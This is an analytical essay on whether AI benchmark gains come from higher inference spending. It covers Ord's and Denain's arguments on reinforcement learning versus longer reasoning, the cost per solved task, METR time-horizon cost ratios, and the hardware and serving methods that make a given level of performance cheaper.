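Among cost-efficient models, the yearly gain on GPQA Diamond is about half as large when cost is held equal. The gain shrinks by 15% on AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified, but both reductions are smaller than the standard error of the original trend. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they capped the budget. The best GPQA Diamond score available below a given price has levelled off, while on AIME a 10-cent run matched the score of a $1 run from about three months earlier.

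The benchmarks differ mainly in how much more the later models cost to run. Adding log cost to a least-squares regression lowers the time coefficient by γ times the yearly rise in log cost. On GPQA Diamond, this implies that the cost of a run grew about 12-fold a year among cost-efficient models, compared with roughly twofold on the other two benchmarks. A tenfold increase in cost helped more on AIME than on GPQA Diamond, but costs there rose much less each year.

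The result for record-setting models is harder to interpret. On GPQA Diamond, the time coefficient stays at 1.00 when cost is added to the regression, so none of the trend among those seven models is associated with spending. This fits poorly with the claim that higher spending accounts for half of the progress. The mismatch is probably not because cost and date rose together and the regression couldn't separate them, since that should have greatly increased the standard error of the time coefficient, which rose only from 0.076 to 0.100. Selection may be a better explanation. A model enters this sample only by beating every earlier score, so costly models that did badly are excluded, which weakens the link between cost and score. On AIME, higher spending is associated with *lower* scores, but one would expect unreliable estimates from fitting three coefficients to five models.

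Gundlach and colleagues report that the record trend on GPQA Diamond is 48% faster than the cost-adjusted one. This figure mixes two samples, since it compares 1.00 for record-setting models with 0.68 for cost-efficient ones.

Even a clean regression result wouldn't show that spending caused the gains. The cost of a run depends on the number of tokens, the size of the model and the seller's margin. A bigger model costs more to run, but it has usually had more training too, and the regression attributes the effects of both to price. Causation can also go the other way, since a company whose model scores best can charge more for it.

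If the association did hold for a single model on GPQA Diamond, the rise from 50% to 60% in the logit table would take about 5 times the spending, and the rise from 90% to 95% about 20 times.

### Ord's case that reasoning gains are rented

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that AIME and SWE-bench Verified scores rose at modest cost because of reinforcement learning (RL), which doesn't directly make inference more expensive. In RL, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. RL follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text.

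Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that RL raises the cost of inference because it mostly teaches a model to make use of longer reasoning. His *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet 3.5, which he assumes was its starting point. It plots Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens the model wrote. With tokens on a logarithmic axis, the points fall on a straight line, so each equal gain in score requires multiplying the number of tokens by the same factor. The gap between Sonnet 3.5 and that line, at equal tokens, is what RL added by itself. The rest of the gain came from reasoning up to 30 times as long.

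| Benchmark | Gain from RL at equal tokens | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The table shows which gains the buyer pays for each time they use the model, but it is less useful for explaining what caused them. The older model couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, and Ord himself says RL taught the newer one to do so. The table also covers only one pair of models.

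Ord's figure for AIME and Gundlach and colleagues' finding that cost explains little of the progress there can both be right, because they come from different comparisons. Ord compares two models from when long reasoning arrived, and thinking longer clearly improves scores on competition mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues follow many models over a year and a half, during which new models kept getting better at the same cost.

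In a second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord asked how much a company gains by doing more RL. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot accuracy on AIME against computing, on a logarithmic axis that covers roughly a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more inference raised o1's accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%, about half the slope. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes twice as many factors of ten, so RL computing would have to grow about 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times more inference.

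He then checked whether the same ratio between RL and inference held elsewhere. A chart from the launch of OpenAI's o3 shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL grew 10,000-fold. By the rule, ten times as much RL should be worth about three times as much inference. o1 does need about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had ten times the RL. o3 also needs about three times as many to match GPT-5, which fits the rule if GPT-5 had ten times the RL of o3, though OpenAI hasn't said that it did.

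The ratio of two also holds when scores are converted to logits. The o1 charts imply a gain of 1.39 logits for each tenfold increase in inference and 0.69 for each tenfold increase in RL. In Gundlach and colleagues' regression, a tenfold increase in spending raises AIME scores by 1.50 logits, which is close to Ord's figure for inference although it comes from dozens of models. On GPQA Diamond the gain is 0.57 logits, so 100 times more spending would lift a score from 20% to only about 44%. Ord allows for such exceptions, but his rule for inference still describes competition mathematics better than science questions.

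Ord argues that RL worked so well despite its inefficiency because companies started from almost nothing. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pre-training computing. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of pre-training adds about 9% to the total training cost, while raising it from 100% to 1,000% multiplies that cost by 5.5. In October 2025 Ord thought that xAI, the maker of Grok, had already reached 100% and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far off.

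Ord also estimated how much more RL a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need. That jump took about 100 times more pre-training, and earlier research suggests that 1,000 times more inference is worth about the same. By his estimate, RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so it would take a millionfold increase. For xAI, that would mean building five new data centers for every chip in its existing one. He concluded that cheap gains from RL were nearly over and that most further gains from computing would have to come from longer reasoning, which customers pay for at every use.

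### Denain's reply

Jean-Stanislas Denain answered in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). He agrees that RL lets models do new tasks largely by making longer outputs useful, and that more inference is often the cheaper way to solve a task that a model can already solve sometimes. He objects to the word "persistent" and to the 10,000 figure.

Denain points out that the cost of a given capability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Denain adds that this decline could slow, because very small models may never be good agents, and small models trained to imitate large ones do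 better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

This answer works well for someone who wants a particular task done and can wait a year. It is less useful to someone who always needs the best model, because by the time this year's best performance is cheap, an expensive new model has surpassed it.

On the 10,000, Denain says the data are thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its o1 charts, and Ord had to read the slopes off a handful of points. Methods have probably improved too, since OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the training bill. His example is the work by Khatri and colleagues, who fitted RL runs with this curve:

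pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the amount of computing used so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the amount of computing at which the run has made half its gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. In the paper's comparison, a recipe called ScaleRL improved more than twice as much as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, for each tenfold increase in computing.

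The size of that difference matters for Ord's number. If a better method doubled the slope for frontier models, the same climb would take 100 times more RL instead of 10,000 times more, which is the same as for inference. It is unclear whether a better method would do this, because Khatri and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, and at far smaller scale than o1 or o3.

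Part of their work also supports Ord. Every recipe has a ceiling, and more computing only brings a run closer to it. A curve they fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run correctly predicted the next 50,000, including the slowdown. Raising the ceiling requires a change of method. For instance, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%.

Two company reports show the same pattern at larger scale. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows log-linear gains from RL on both training and held-out problems, meaning that each equal gain requires multiplying the amount of computing by the same factor. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) claims a recipe that sustains such gains for a long time. Both companies present this as good news, and it does make gains predictable, but Ord thinks this kind of curve will become unaffordable.

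There may be no fixed exchange rate between RL and inference. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained open-weight models with RL and then let them try each problem up to 1,024 times. In mathematics, the trained models usually did better on the first try, but the untrained ones solved more problems given all 1,024, so RL mostly saved attempts that a buyer could have paid for instead. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, RL raised Qwen's first-try success from 3.8% to 9.9% and its success within 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%. Because the untrained model still fell well short after 1,024 tries, replacing RL with inference on those problems would have been very expensive.

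### Longer reasoning in 2026

Ord's forecast depends on longer reasoning continuing to improve performance. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks mix several kinds of thinking, scores each model separately at each reasoning level. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gained roughly 0.6 to 0.9 logits between low and high effort, about as much as the gap between two different frontier models. GPT 5.4 Pro gained 0.012 logits between high and extra high effort, which is indistinguishable from zero. Logical reasoning kept improving at the higher settings, while spatial tasks gained most from the first increase in effort.

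*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that the accuracy of 19 open-weight models stopped rising at a moderate amount of computing on school-level mathematics, but continued to rise well beyond that point on AIME and GPQA. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked answers as the token budget grew and found that extra reasoning can even lead models to replace correct answers with wrong ones. So improving a record by reasoning longer costs the most on benchmarks that models have nearly finished, and longer reasoning brings larger gains again on new, harder benchmarks.

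Training can also make reasoning shorter. Meta rewarded Muse Spark for correct answers and penalised it for thinking time. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its reasoning again and scored higher still. If reinforcement learning can shorten reasoning in this way, the extra tokens in Ord's comparison of Sonnet models partly reflect immature training.

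Newer models also need less written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without writing anything down when their pre-training makes them better at predicting text. Some architecture changes also help. These improvements can raise scores without more RL or longer answers, a possibility that Ord's argument largely discounts because he thought pre-training had stalled. Denain noticed the trend toward less written reasoning in February, and warned that it may depend on larger models, which cost more per token.

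GPT-6 Astra fits that warning. Artificial Analysis found that it scored 6 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol and used fewer tokens, but each token cost more, so the cost per task rose from $1.99 to $3.26. Less than three weeks later, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI released a model that scored only one point below GPT-6 Astra and cost $0.72 per task. That last point therefore cost an extra $2.54 per task, about three and a half times the newer model's entire cost. By November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol had matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of its cost per task, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than both.

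## The cost of a solved task

Artificial Analysis averages the cost of running a model over all the tasks in its index, including those the model gets wrong. A buyer who needs working software or a correct tax return also pays for the failed attempts, and often pays a person to find them. The cost per solved task is the expected spending, including failures, to get one task done correctly.

### Attempts, checks and retries

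Suppose a buyer has a model attempt a task, checks the result, and repeats until a result passes. If each attempt costs A, each check costs V and an attempt succeeds with probability p, the buyer needs 1/p attempts on average. So:

cost per solved task = (A + V) ÷ p

The cost of checking can decide which of two models is better value:

| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $0.10 | $0.50 |
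| Success rate | 40% | 90% |
| Cost per solved task, free checks | $0.25 | $0.56 |
| Cost per solved task, $5 checks | $12.75 | $6.11 |

The two models cost the same per solved task, 80 cents, when a check costs 22 cents. At $150 an hour, 22 cents buys about five seconds of an engineer's time, so the cheap model is better value only where software does the checking, for example by running a program's tests.

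The cost of checking also limits how much price cuts can save. If the expensive model's attempts became 13 times cheaper, which is Epoch AI's average for a year, a solved task with a $5 check would still cost $5.60. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99% at the old price would save slightly more, bringing the cost to $5.56. Token prices are therefore a poor guide to next year's costs for work that a person must review. A fall in the cost per solved task may also just reflect a higher success rate. In that case capability has already improved, so the fall can't be used to predict the improvement.

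The formula holds only if every retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. A model that averages 40% might have a 70% chance on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest. The buyer would then need an average of 5.7 attempts per task instead of 2.5. With free checks, the cheap model would cost 57 cents per solved task, more than twice the figure in the table. If the model can never do some of the tasks, the buyer also needs a rule for when to stop retrying.

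The check must also catch the failures. If it misses one failure in ten, 13% of the results the buyer accepts from the cheap model are wrong, compared with about 1% from the expensive one. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. It suggests measuring reliability p in "nines", calculated as −log₁₀(1 − p), so that 90% is one nine and 99% is two. Even professional evaluators can miss failures. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, who works at METR, said that it may overestimate its agents because it scores them automatically.

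When checking answers is reliable and nearly free, a buyer can make up for a very low success rate by paying for more tries. METR cites AlphaCode, a system for programming problems, whose accuracy rose from close to zero with one try to over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. On problems like these, the cost per solved task can be enormous but finite well before any model is reliable, and that can be an early sign that a cheaper version of the ability may follow. When a person must check each try, reviewing that many would be far too expensive.

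### Cost-of-pass

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) use the formula without the cost of checking, defining cost-of-pass as the expected cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. They estimate both numbers for each problem by running the model several times, which avoids averages that hide which tasks are easy and which are impossible. If a model never solves a problem, its cost-of-pass for that problem is infinite.

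To keep the average finite, they add a human expert, who costs an hourly fee and, by assumption, almost always gets the answer right. The frontier cost-of-pass is the price of the cheapest option for each problem, whether model or expert, averaged over all the problems. With one model and an expert to choose from, the average costs per problem were:

| Model | Two-digit addition | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) |
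|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | $0.00005 | $18.58 | $15.33 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | $0.0007 | $10.43 | $8.67 |
| GPT-4o | $0.0023 | $14.07 | $14.01 |
| o1 | $0.019 | $8.07 | $2.85 |
| o3-mini | $0.0011 | $8.18 | $2.03 |

Every model is accurate on addition, so the smallest has the lowest cost per solved task, about one four-hundredth of o1's. On AIME, the reasoning models cost much less per solved task, even though their tokens cost more.

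In the AIME column, both Llama figures are whole multiples of 67 cents, as one would expect if an expert cost $20 a problem and took over 23 of the 30 problems from the small model and 13 from the large one. On that reading, o3-mini's $2.03 is the expert's fee for three problems, averaged over all 30, plus about 3 cents a problem for the model. Nearly all of the fall in cost would then come from models solving problems that used to need a person, and almost none from cheaper tokens.

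Between May 2024 and February 2025, the frontier cost-of-pass fell on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on AIME. Erol and colleagues fitted the curve a·e^(−bt) + c, in which only the part of the cost above c keeps halving. That part halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME, which would make it 24 times and 3.2 times smaller in a year. The whole cost falls more slowly. On basic arithmetic and factual questions, costs generally dropped with the first models and then levelled off.

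Majority voting, a common way of getting better answers from the same model, has the model answer three or four times and takes the most common answer. It did not lower the cost of a solved task on any of the six benchmarks. Three votes triple the cost, so the success rate would have to more than triple to save money. If at least two of the three answers must be right, the success rate becomes 3p² − 2p³, where p is the success rate of a single answer. This is never more than 1.125 times p.

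Adding a cost for checks changes that result, because voting leaves the buyer one answer to check instead of three. If a check costs $5 and a model costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, voting lowers the cost per solved task from $5.67 to $5.45. Cost-of-pass omits checks, so it favours cheap, unreliable attempts. According to METR's note, the cost measures in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, include expert review and the human labour of redoing bad results.

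### Ord's hourly rates

Most of the evidence on whether AI work is getting more expensive compared with human work comes from METR's tests of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with 50% probability, where length is the time a skilled human would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures difficulty, since agents that complete a task typically finish it several times faster than people do.

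A rising horizon doesn't show whether the model is affordable to use on tasks of that length. If horizons triple in a year and the cost of the longest tasks also triples, AI costs the same as before relative to human labor. If the cost grows faster, each new record is less useful commercially than the last. METR's total spending can't settle this, because METR gives models large budgets to find their best performance and sometimes spends many times more than the result required.

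*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) uses a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against spending. Each model has what Ord calls a sweet spot, the point on its curve where the cost per hour of human work is lowest. Before that point, 1% more spending lengthens the horizon by more than 1%, and after it by less. Ord also marks a saturation point, where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

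The sweet spots ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs near the top of the curves were much higher. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve began to flatten, GPT-5 cost $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. At that rate, o3 needs a budget of about $525 for a task it fails half the time.

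Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that extra spending accounts for part of METR's trend. He concluded that the use of agents in real work would fall further behind their measured horizons.

He acknowledged that the evidence was thin. The chart covered a handful of models, and he compared cost with horizon instead of release date. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of o1, an unusually expensive model, and he thought the true costs might be several times lower. Two months later, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he described the result as "weak evidence of a noisy trend". He still expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027 onwards.

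Rein's account of METR's own spending was more favourable to AI. METR limited its agents to about 8 million tokens a task, and he estimated that the longer tasks cost at most a tenth of a qualified person's pay. But he expected very long tasks to become expensive, because newer models make better use of extra computing.

### Larger tasks or more spending per task

Greenblatt (2026) argued in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that two trends can raise the cost of a task. Models may take on larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, or they may use more compute relative to the size of the task, and only the second trend is inference scaling. The two can be separated using the cost ratio, which is a model's cost for a task divided by a skilled human's pay for it.

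Suppose an engineer earns $120 an hour. Last year's best model did one-hour tasks for $3, and this year's does four-hour tasks for $12. The cost per task has quadrupled, but it is 2.5% of the engineer's cost in both years, so the same change could happen again. If a four-hour task cost $240 with the new model, that would be 50% of the engineer's cost, and doubling the price once more would make the two equally expensive.

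By this test, the longer reasoning in Ord's earlier comparison of two Sonnet models was inference scaling, because the newer model wrote up to 30 times as many tokens on the same exam questions. Greenblatt suspected that most of agents' progress during 2025 was of the repeatable kind, but he had no measurements to show it and drew his graphs with invented data. He thought AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably did rely partly on much higher spending relative to human cost.

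Ord replied that METR's curves only partly match this account. On short tasks, some models' horizons grew as roughly the fifth power of spending, much faster than the one-for-one growth Greenblatt had assumed. But the curves of o1, o3 and GPT-5 crossed, so the newer model wasn't always cheaper for a given horizon. Even a new model that was better at every budget could have a higher minimum hourly rate than its predecessor.

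Greenblatt answered that METR's curves don't show the best a model can do on each budget. METR had given each agent one large budget and worked out what it would have achieved if stopped earlier. An agent that writes up its answer only near the end of its budget scores badly at every smaller budget, even if it could have finished sooner when told to hurry. Ord accepted the point, which weakens his estimates of hourly cost but also means that METR's chart can't be used to confirm Greenblatt's account.

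Other tests support parts of both views. METR's July note quotes a 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models improve mainly because they can do more tasks and do them more reliably, with efficiency playing a smaller part. METR adds that new models often make the most difference at high spending, which fits Ord's view that the gains appear where bills are large. But METR also says an earlier model could hardly have reached the same scores at any price.

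### The cost ratio in METR's data

In the comments on *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, as copied to the blog of Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research, a reader suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than horizons. Another commenter linked their own analysis, which does something close to this using METR's data on individual runs. The analyst estimated each run's cost by multiplying its tokens by the simple average of the model's input and output prices, then divided by METR's figure for the human cost of the task. The estimates came reasonably close to the exact costs METR had recorded for a few tasks.

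The analyst took each model's successful runs on tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as that model's horizon. The median cost ratio was roughly 3% for current frontier models, and it hadn't risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Among successful runs, longer tasks didn't have higher cost ratios than shorter ones either.

The analyst then asked how fast horizons grow for a buyer with a limited budget. The affordable time horizon is the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing for less than a set fraction of the human cost. It comes from two fitted curves, one for the chance that the model succeeds at each task length and one for the chance that a successful run stays under that cost limit. Multiplying them gives the chance that the model succeeds within the limit.

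If inference spending is limited to 1/32 of an engineer's wages, a two-hour task that would cost $240 in wages gets at most $7.50 of inference. Tight limits shortened the horizons somewhat and excluded some models, but horizons still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months across the different limits, including 1/32 and no limit. If higher spending relative to human wages had driven METR's trend, the horizon under a 1/32 limit should have grown much more slowly.

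The same analyst explained why Ord's hourly rates were so high. Ord divided the budget at which a model reaches its horizon by the length of that horizon. But the budget is the most the model can spend on any one task, while the horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths. Above about $10 a task, GPT-5's horizon grew mostly because the model began to complete tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Ord's method therefore divides the price of completing something like a four-hour task by a horizon of about 1.6 hours.

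This mismatch in length would overstate the hourly rate by a factor of 2.5. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from treating the ceiling as the typical cost. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method required a budget above $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Across models, the analyst found that the method's hourly cost was 9 to 64 times the median for successful runs near the horizon. An error that varies so much between models could easily produce a false trend.

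The 3% figure has the opposite fault, because it leaves out failed runs. When successes and failures cost different amounts, the formula becomes:

cost per solved task = cost of a success + ((1 − p) ÷ p) × cost of a failure

At the 50% horizon, a buyer pays for one failure per success on average. If each run costs 3% of human pay, a solved task costs 6%. If a stuck agent keeps going and spends ten times as much as a successful run, a solved task costs 33%. When the analyst included failures in the calculation, the median ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spend heavily when they fail, and hardly changed for most other models. But a median can hide a few very expensive failures that the buyer still has to pay for.

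The affordable horizon holds up better because it limits spending to 1/32 of human cost and requires at least a 50% chance of success within that limit. A buyer would need at most two attempts on average, so a solved task would cost no more than 1/16 of what the human would charge, again assuming independent retries. That figure excludes checking. If reviewing a result takes a tenth of the time needed to do the task, two reviews cost 20% of human pay, more than three times as much as the inference.

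Both sides of the dispute depend on a small set of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 samples between one and four hours long, the range that mattered in 2025, and METR estimates rather than measures human times for some of its tasks. If people would finish those tasks faster than estimated, the true cost ratios are higher than 3%. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also argues that the tasks are unrealistic and notes that horizons are much shorter if the model must succeed 80% of the time. At that success rate, the affordable horizon still doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months.

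For the trend, the cost-ratio analysis is the stronger of the two because it covers more models and newer ones, uses the token counts of individual runs, and gives nearly the same growth rate under very different spending limits. The 3% figure is best read as the lowest plausible cost for a buyer who can recognise success for free.

### Tasks beyond the horizon

Cheap attempts make it tempting to use a model on tasks much longer than its horizon and simply retry. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, tested that idea with a rough calculation, using Ord's earlier model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work. On a task of length L, a model with horizon H then succeeds with probability (1/2)^(L/H). Human cost grows in proportion to L, but the number of attempts needed grows exponentially. If r is the cost of one attempt as a share of human pay,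 the model is cheaper than a person only up to this length:

L = H × log₂(1/r)

At r = 3%, the limit is about 5 horizons if checking is free, and making attempts ten times cheaper would raise it to 8.4. If each check costs 10% of human pay, the limit is 2.9 horizons at today's inference costs and 3.3 after the same tenfold cut. Doubling the horizon doubles the limit in either case. Stakenborg concluded that lower costs can't move the limit much and that only a longer horizon can, which is too strong if checking is free.

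The assumption of a constant failure rate is probably wrong. Ord, who proposed the model, later said that Gus Hamilton's reanalysis had shown fairly convincingly that the chance of failing per minute declines as tasks get longer. Retries of long tasks would then succeed more often than the exponential model predicts. Hamilton's and METR's estimates of the task length at which models are 99% reliable also differ by a factor of 20, so estimates of the cost of highly reliable work are still very uncertain.

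### Prices per task in the wider market

METR's tasks come with human prices but cover few models. Zhu's price index covers hundreds, and Zhu also tried to measure whether the price of a completed task had fallen at equal capability. The price per task in this series is the model's list price multiplied by the output tokens it needs for a fixed set of evaluation tasks, and Zhu ran the same hedonic regression on it as on token prices. Three versions of the index gave these results:

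| Version | Period | Change per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regression for all months | Apr 2025 to Jul 2026 | 36% rise | 46% fall to 326% rise |
| 7-month rolling windows | Sep 2025 to Jul 2026 | 120% rise | 15% fall to 475% rise |
| 13-month rolling windows | Mar 2026 to Jul 2026 | 38% fall | 77% fall to 86% rise |

The versions differ even in the direction of the change, and every interval is consistent with no change. Zhu concludes that the data don't establish a decline, and has withdrawn the per-task result reported in the first version of the paper.

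The token counts are the main weakness. Artificial Analysis measured them once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied each count to all the earlier months, so two thirds of the observations rely on a measurement made later. The series therefore can't show changes in a model's token use over time. The series also doesn't divide by a success rate, so it measures the price of finishing an evaluation whether or not the answers are right. The regression accounts for capability separately.

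### What agents spent on a real optimisation problem

METR (2026) made a more direct measurement using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR compared the returns on money spent on agents and on people. The expenditure horizon is its term for the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value only below this budget.

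Two of the contest's most active contributors suggested that each 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that failed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. Erol and colleagues leave out such failures by treating the human expert as near-perfect.

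METR then had six models try to improve on the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds, and spent more than $10,000 in total. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, the price of 20 hours of human work. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress during their runs, but when METR retested their final programs, the gains turned out to be random variation in training time. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Even for the best models, only about 70% of the contributions met the maintainer's standards for merging into the project.

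Tokens were a small part of the bill. Experiments on rented chips made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's setup gave the agents constant access to expensive machines. Cheaper inference would hardly have changed the total. METR also thought that cheaper experiments would neither change the expenditure horizons dramatically nor increase the agents' largest speedup.

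When an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, running it twice doesn't double the gain. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and once it has found them, further spending yields little. The second attempt is therefore worth less than the first, which violates the assumption of independent retries behind the formula for the cost of a solved task.

The results are from July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since. METR also tested only agents working alone, so an engineer working with GPT-5.5 might have done more for the same money than either could alone.

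## Hardware, software and distillation

A fixed level of performance gets cheaper for several technical reasons at once, and only some of them help a company build its next frontier model. Before the seller's margin, the cost of a result is roughly a product:

cost of a result = tokens processed × active parameters × cost per active parameter

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. In an early draft of the MIT work on prices, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues called the number of active parameters the most important factor in the price of serving a model, because arithmetic and memory traffic both grow in proportion to it. Better chips and serving software lower the cost per parameter, smaller models need fewer parameters, and shorter reasoning uses fewer tokens. Halving the cost per parameter, the number of parameters and the number of tokens cuts the cost of a result to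 one eighth.

### Computation per dollar

Public figures on chips compare speed with purchase price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) divides a chip's theoretical peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic by its inflation-adjusted price. Epoch AI calculates the price per chip by dividing the launch price of an eight-chip Nvidia server by eight and adjusting for inflation. The 1.49-fold yearly improvement quoted earlier is in speed per dollar of purchase price.

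A company that sells tokens faces different costs. It may rent its chips, it usually stores numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, and its chips spend much of their time during decode waiting for memory, so peak speed matters less. Tests of real serving can show larger gains. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed recorded coding-agent sessions on many kinds of chip. On Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, Nvidia's B300 did 12 times as much work per dollar as its older H100. If about three years separate the two chips, that is a 2.3-fold gain per year.

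Some of that gain comes from software. Running the same model with the same serving program, Nvidia's chips performed over 20 times better than AMD's when each user received 90 tokens a second. For another model, GLM 5.3, Quilici and colleagues concluded that at 150 tokens a second AMD's chips would produce more expensive tokens than Nvidia's even if AMD gave the chips away. Yet the two makers' chips performed similarly on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the gaps depend mostly on how well programmers have adapted each model to each chip.

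Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Better chips make both training and inference cheaper, so they help the next frontier model, but slowly. With compute per dollar growing 1.49-fold a year, a company with a flat budget would need eleven and a half years to match the hundredfold increase in pre-training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

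### Serving methods

Batching, or serving many customers at once on one machine, produced the 55-fold saving in Epoch AI's simplified model of a rack. Sellers use smaller batches than the cheapest size because each customer's text arrives more slowly as the batch grows.

Caching saves the most on agents. With 384 agent sessions running on a B300 server, Quilici and colleagues found that over 90% of the input came from the cache. A badly organised cache loses most of this saving. When they split MiniMax M3's cache among four groups of chips, only 28.8% of the input came from it, out of a possible 96%, because a session sent to the wrong group had to process its input again from the beginning.

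In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one parallel pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, so it can produce several tokens while reading its parameters about once.

A mixture-of-experts model splits many of its parameters into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion, or about 3%, for each token. Gundlach and colleagues found such models on much of the middle and upper part of the open-weight price-performance frontier, while ordinary dense models were better value at the lowest scores. They don't conclude that the architecture caused this pattern, because the mixture-of-experts models in their sample were often newer and better trained in other ways.

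These methods also help with training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts. They probably help less than average token prices suggest, because the MIT draft found that input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices, and reinforcement learning depends mostly on output. Mixture-of-experts designs contribute more directly to the frontier, since they let a company add parameters without raising the cost per token proportionally.

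### Smaller models and shorter reasoning

A newer small model often matches an older large one. Developers achieve this with better training data and architectures, which they can reuse in larger models. They also "overtrain" small models on far more text than would be efficient if training were the only cost. Overtraining raises training costs to lower inference costs, and it does not advance the frontier. The remaining method, distillation, is common and complicated, so it is discussed separately below.

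Among the higher-scoring models in the MIT draft, the cost per parameter fell relatively little, so their savings must have come largely from needing fewer active parameters.

When models use fewer tokens to reason, the cost of a task can fall even as token prices rise. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score with about 5 million output tokens instead of 43 million. The total cost fell about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

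Part of the saving comes from training models to be brief, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, and part comes from the models being better. For example, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score as o4-mini at high effort. A price fall of this sort is therefore good evidence that the frontier has moved, but it appears only when the better model does.

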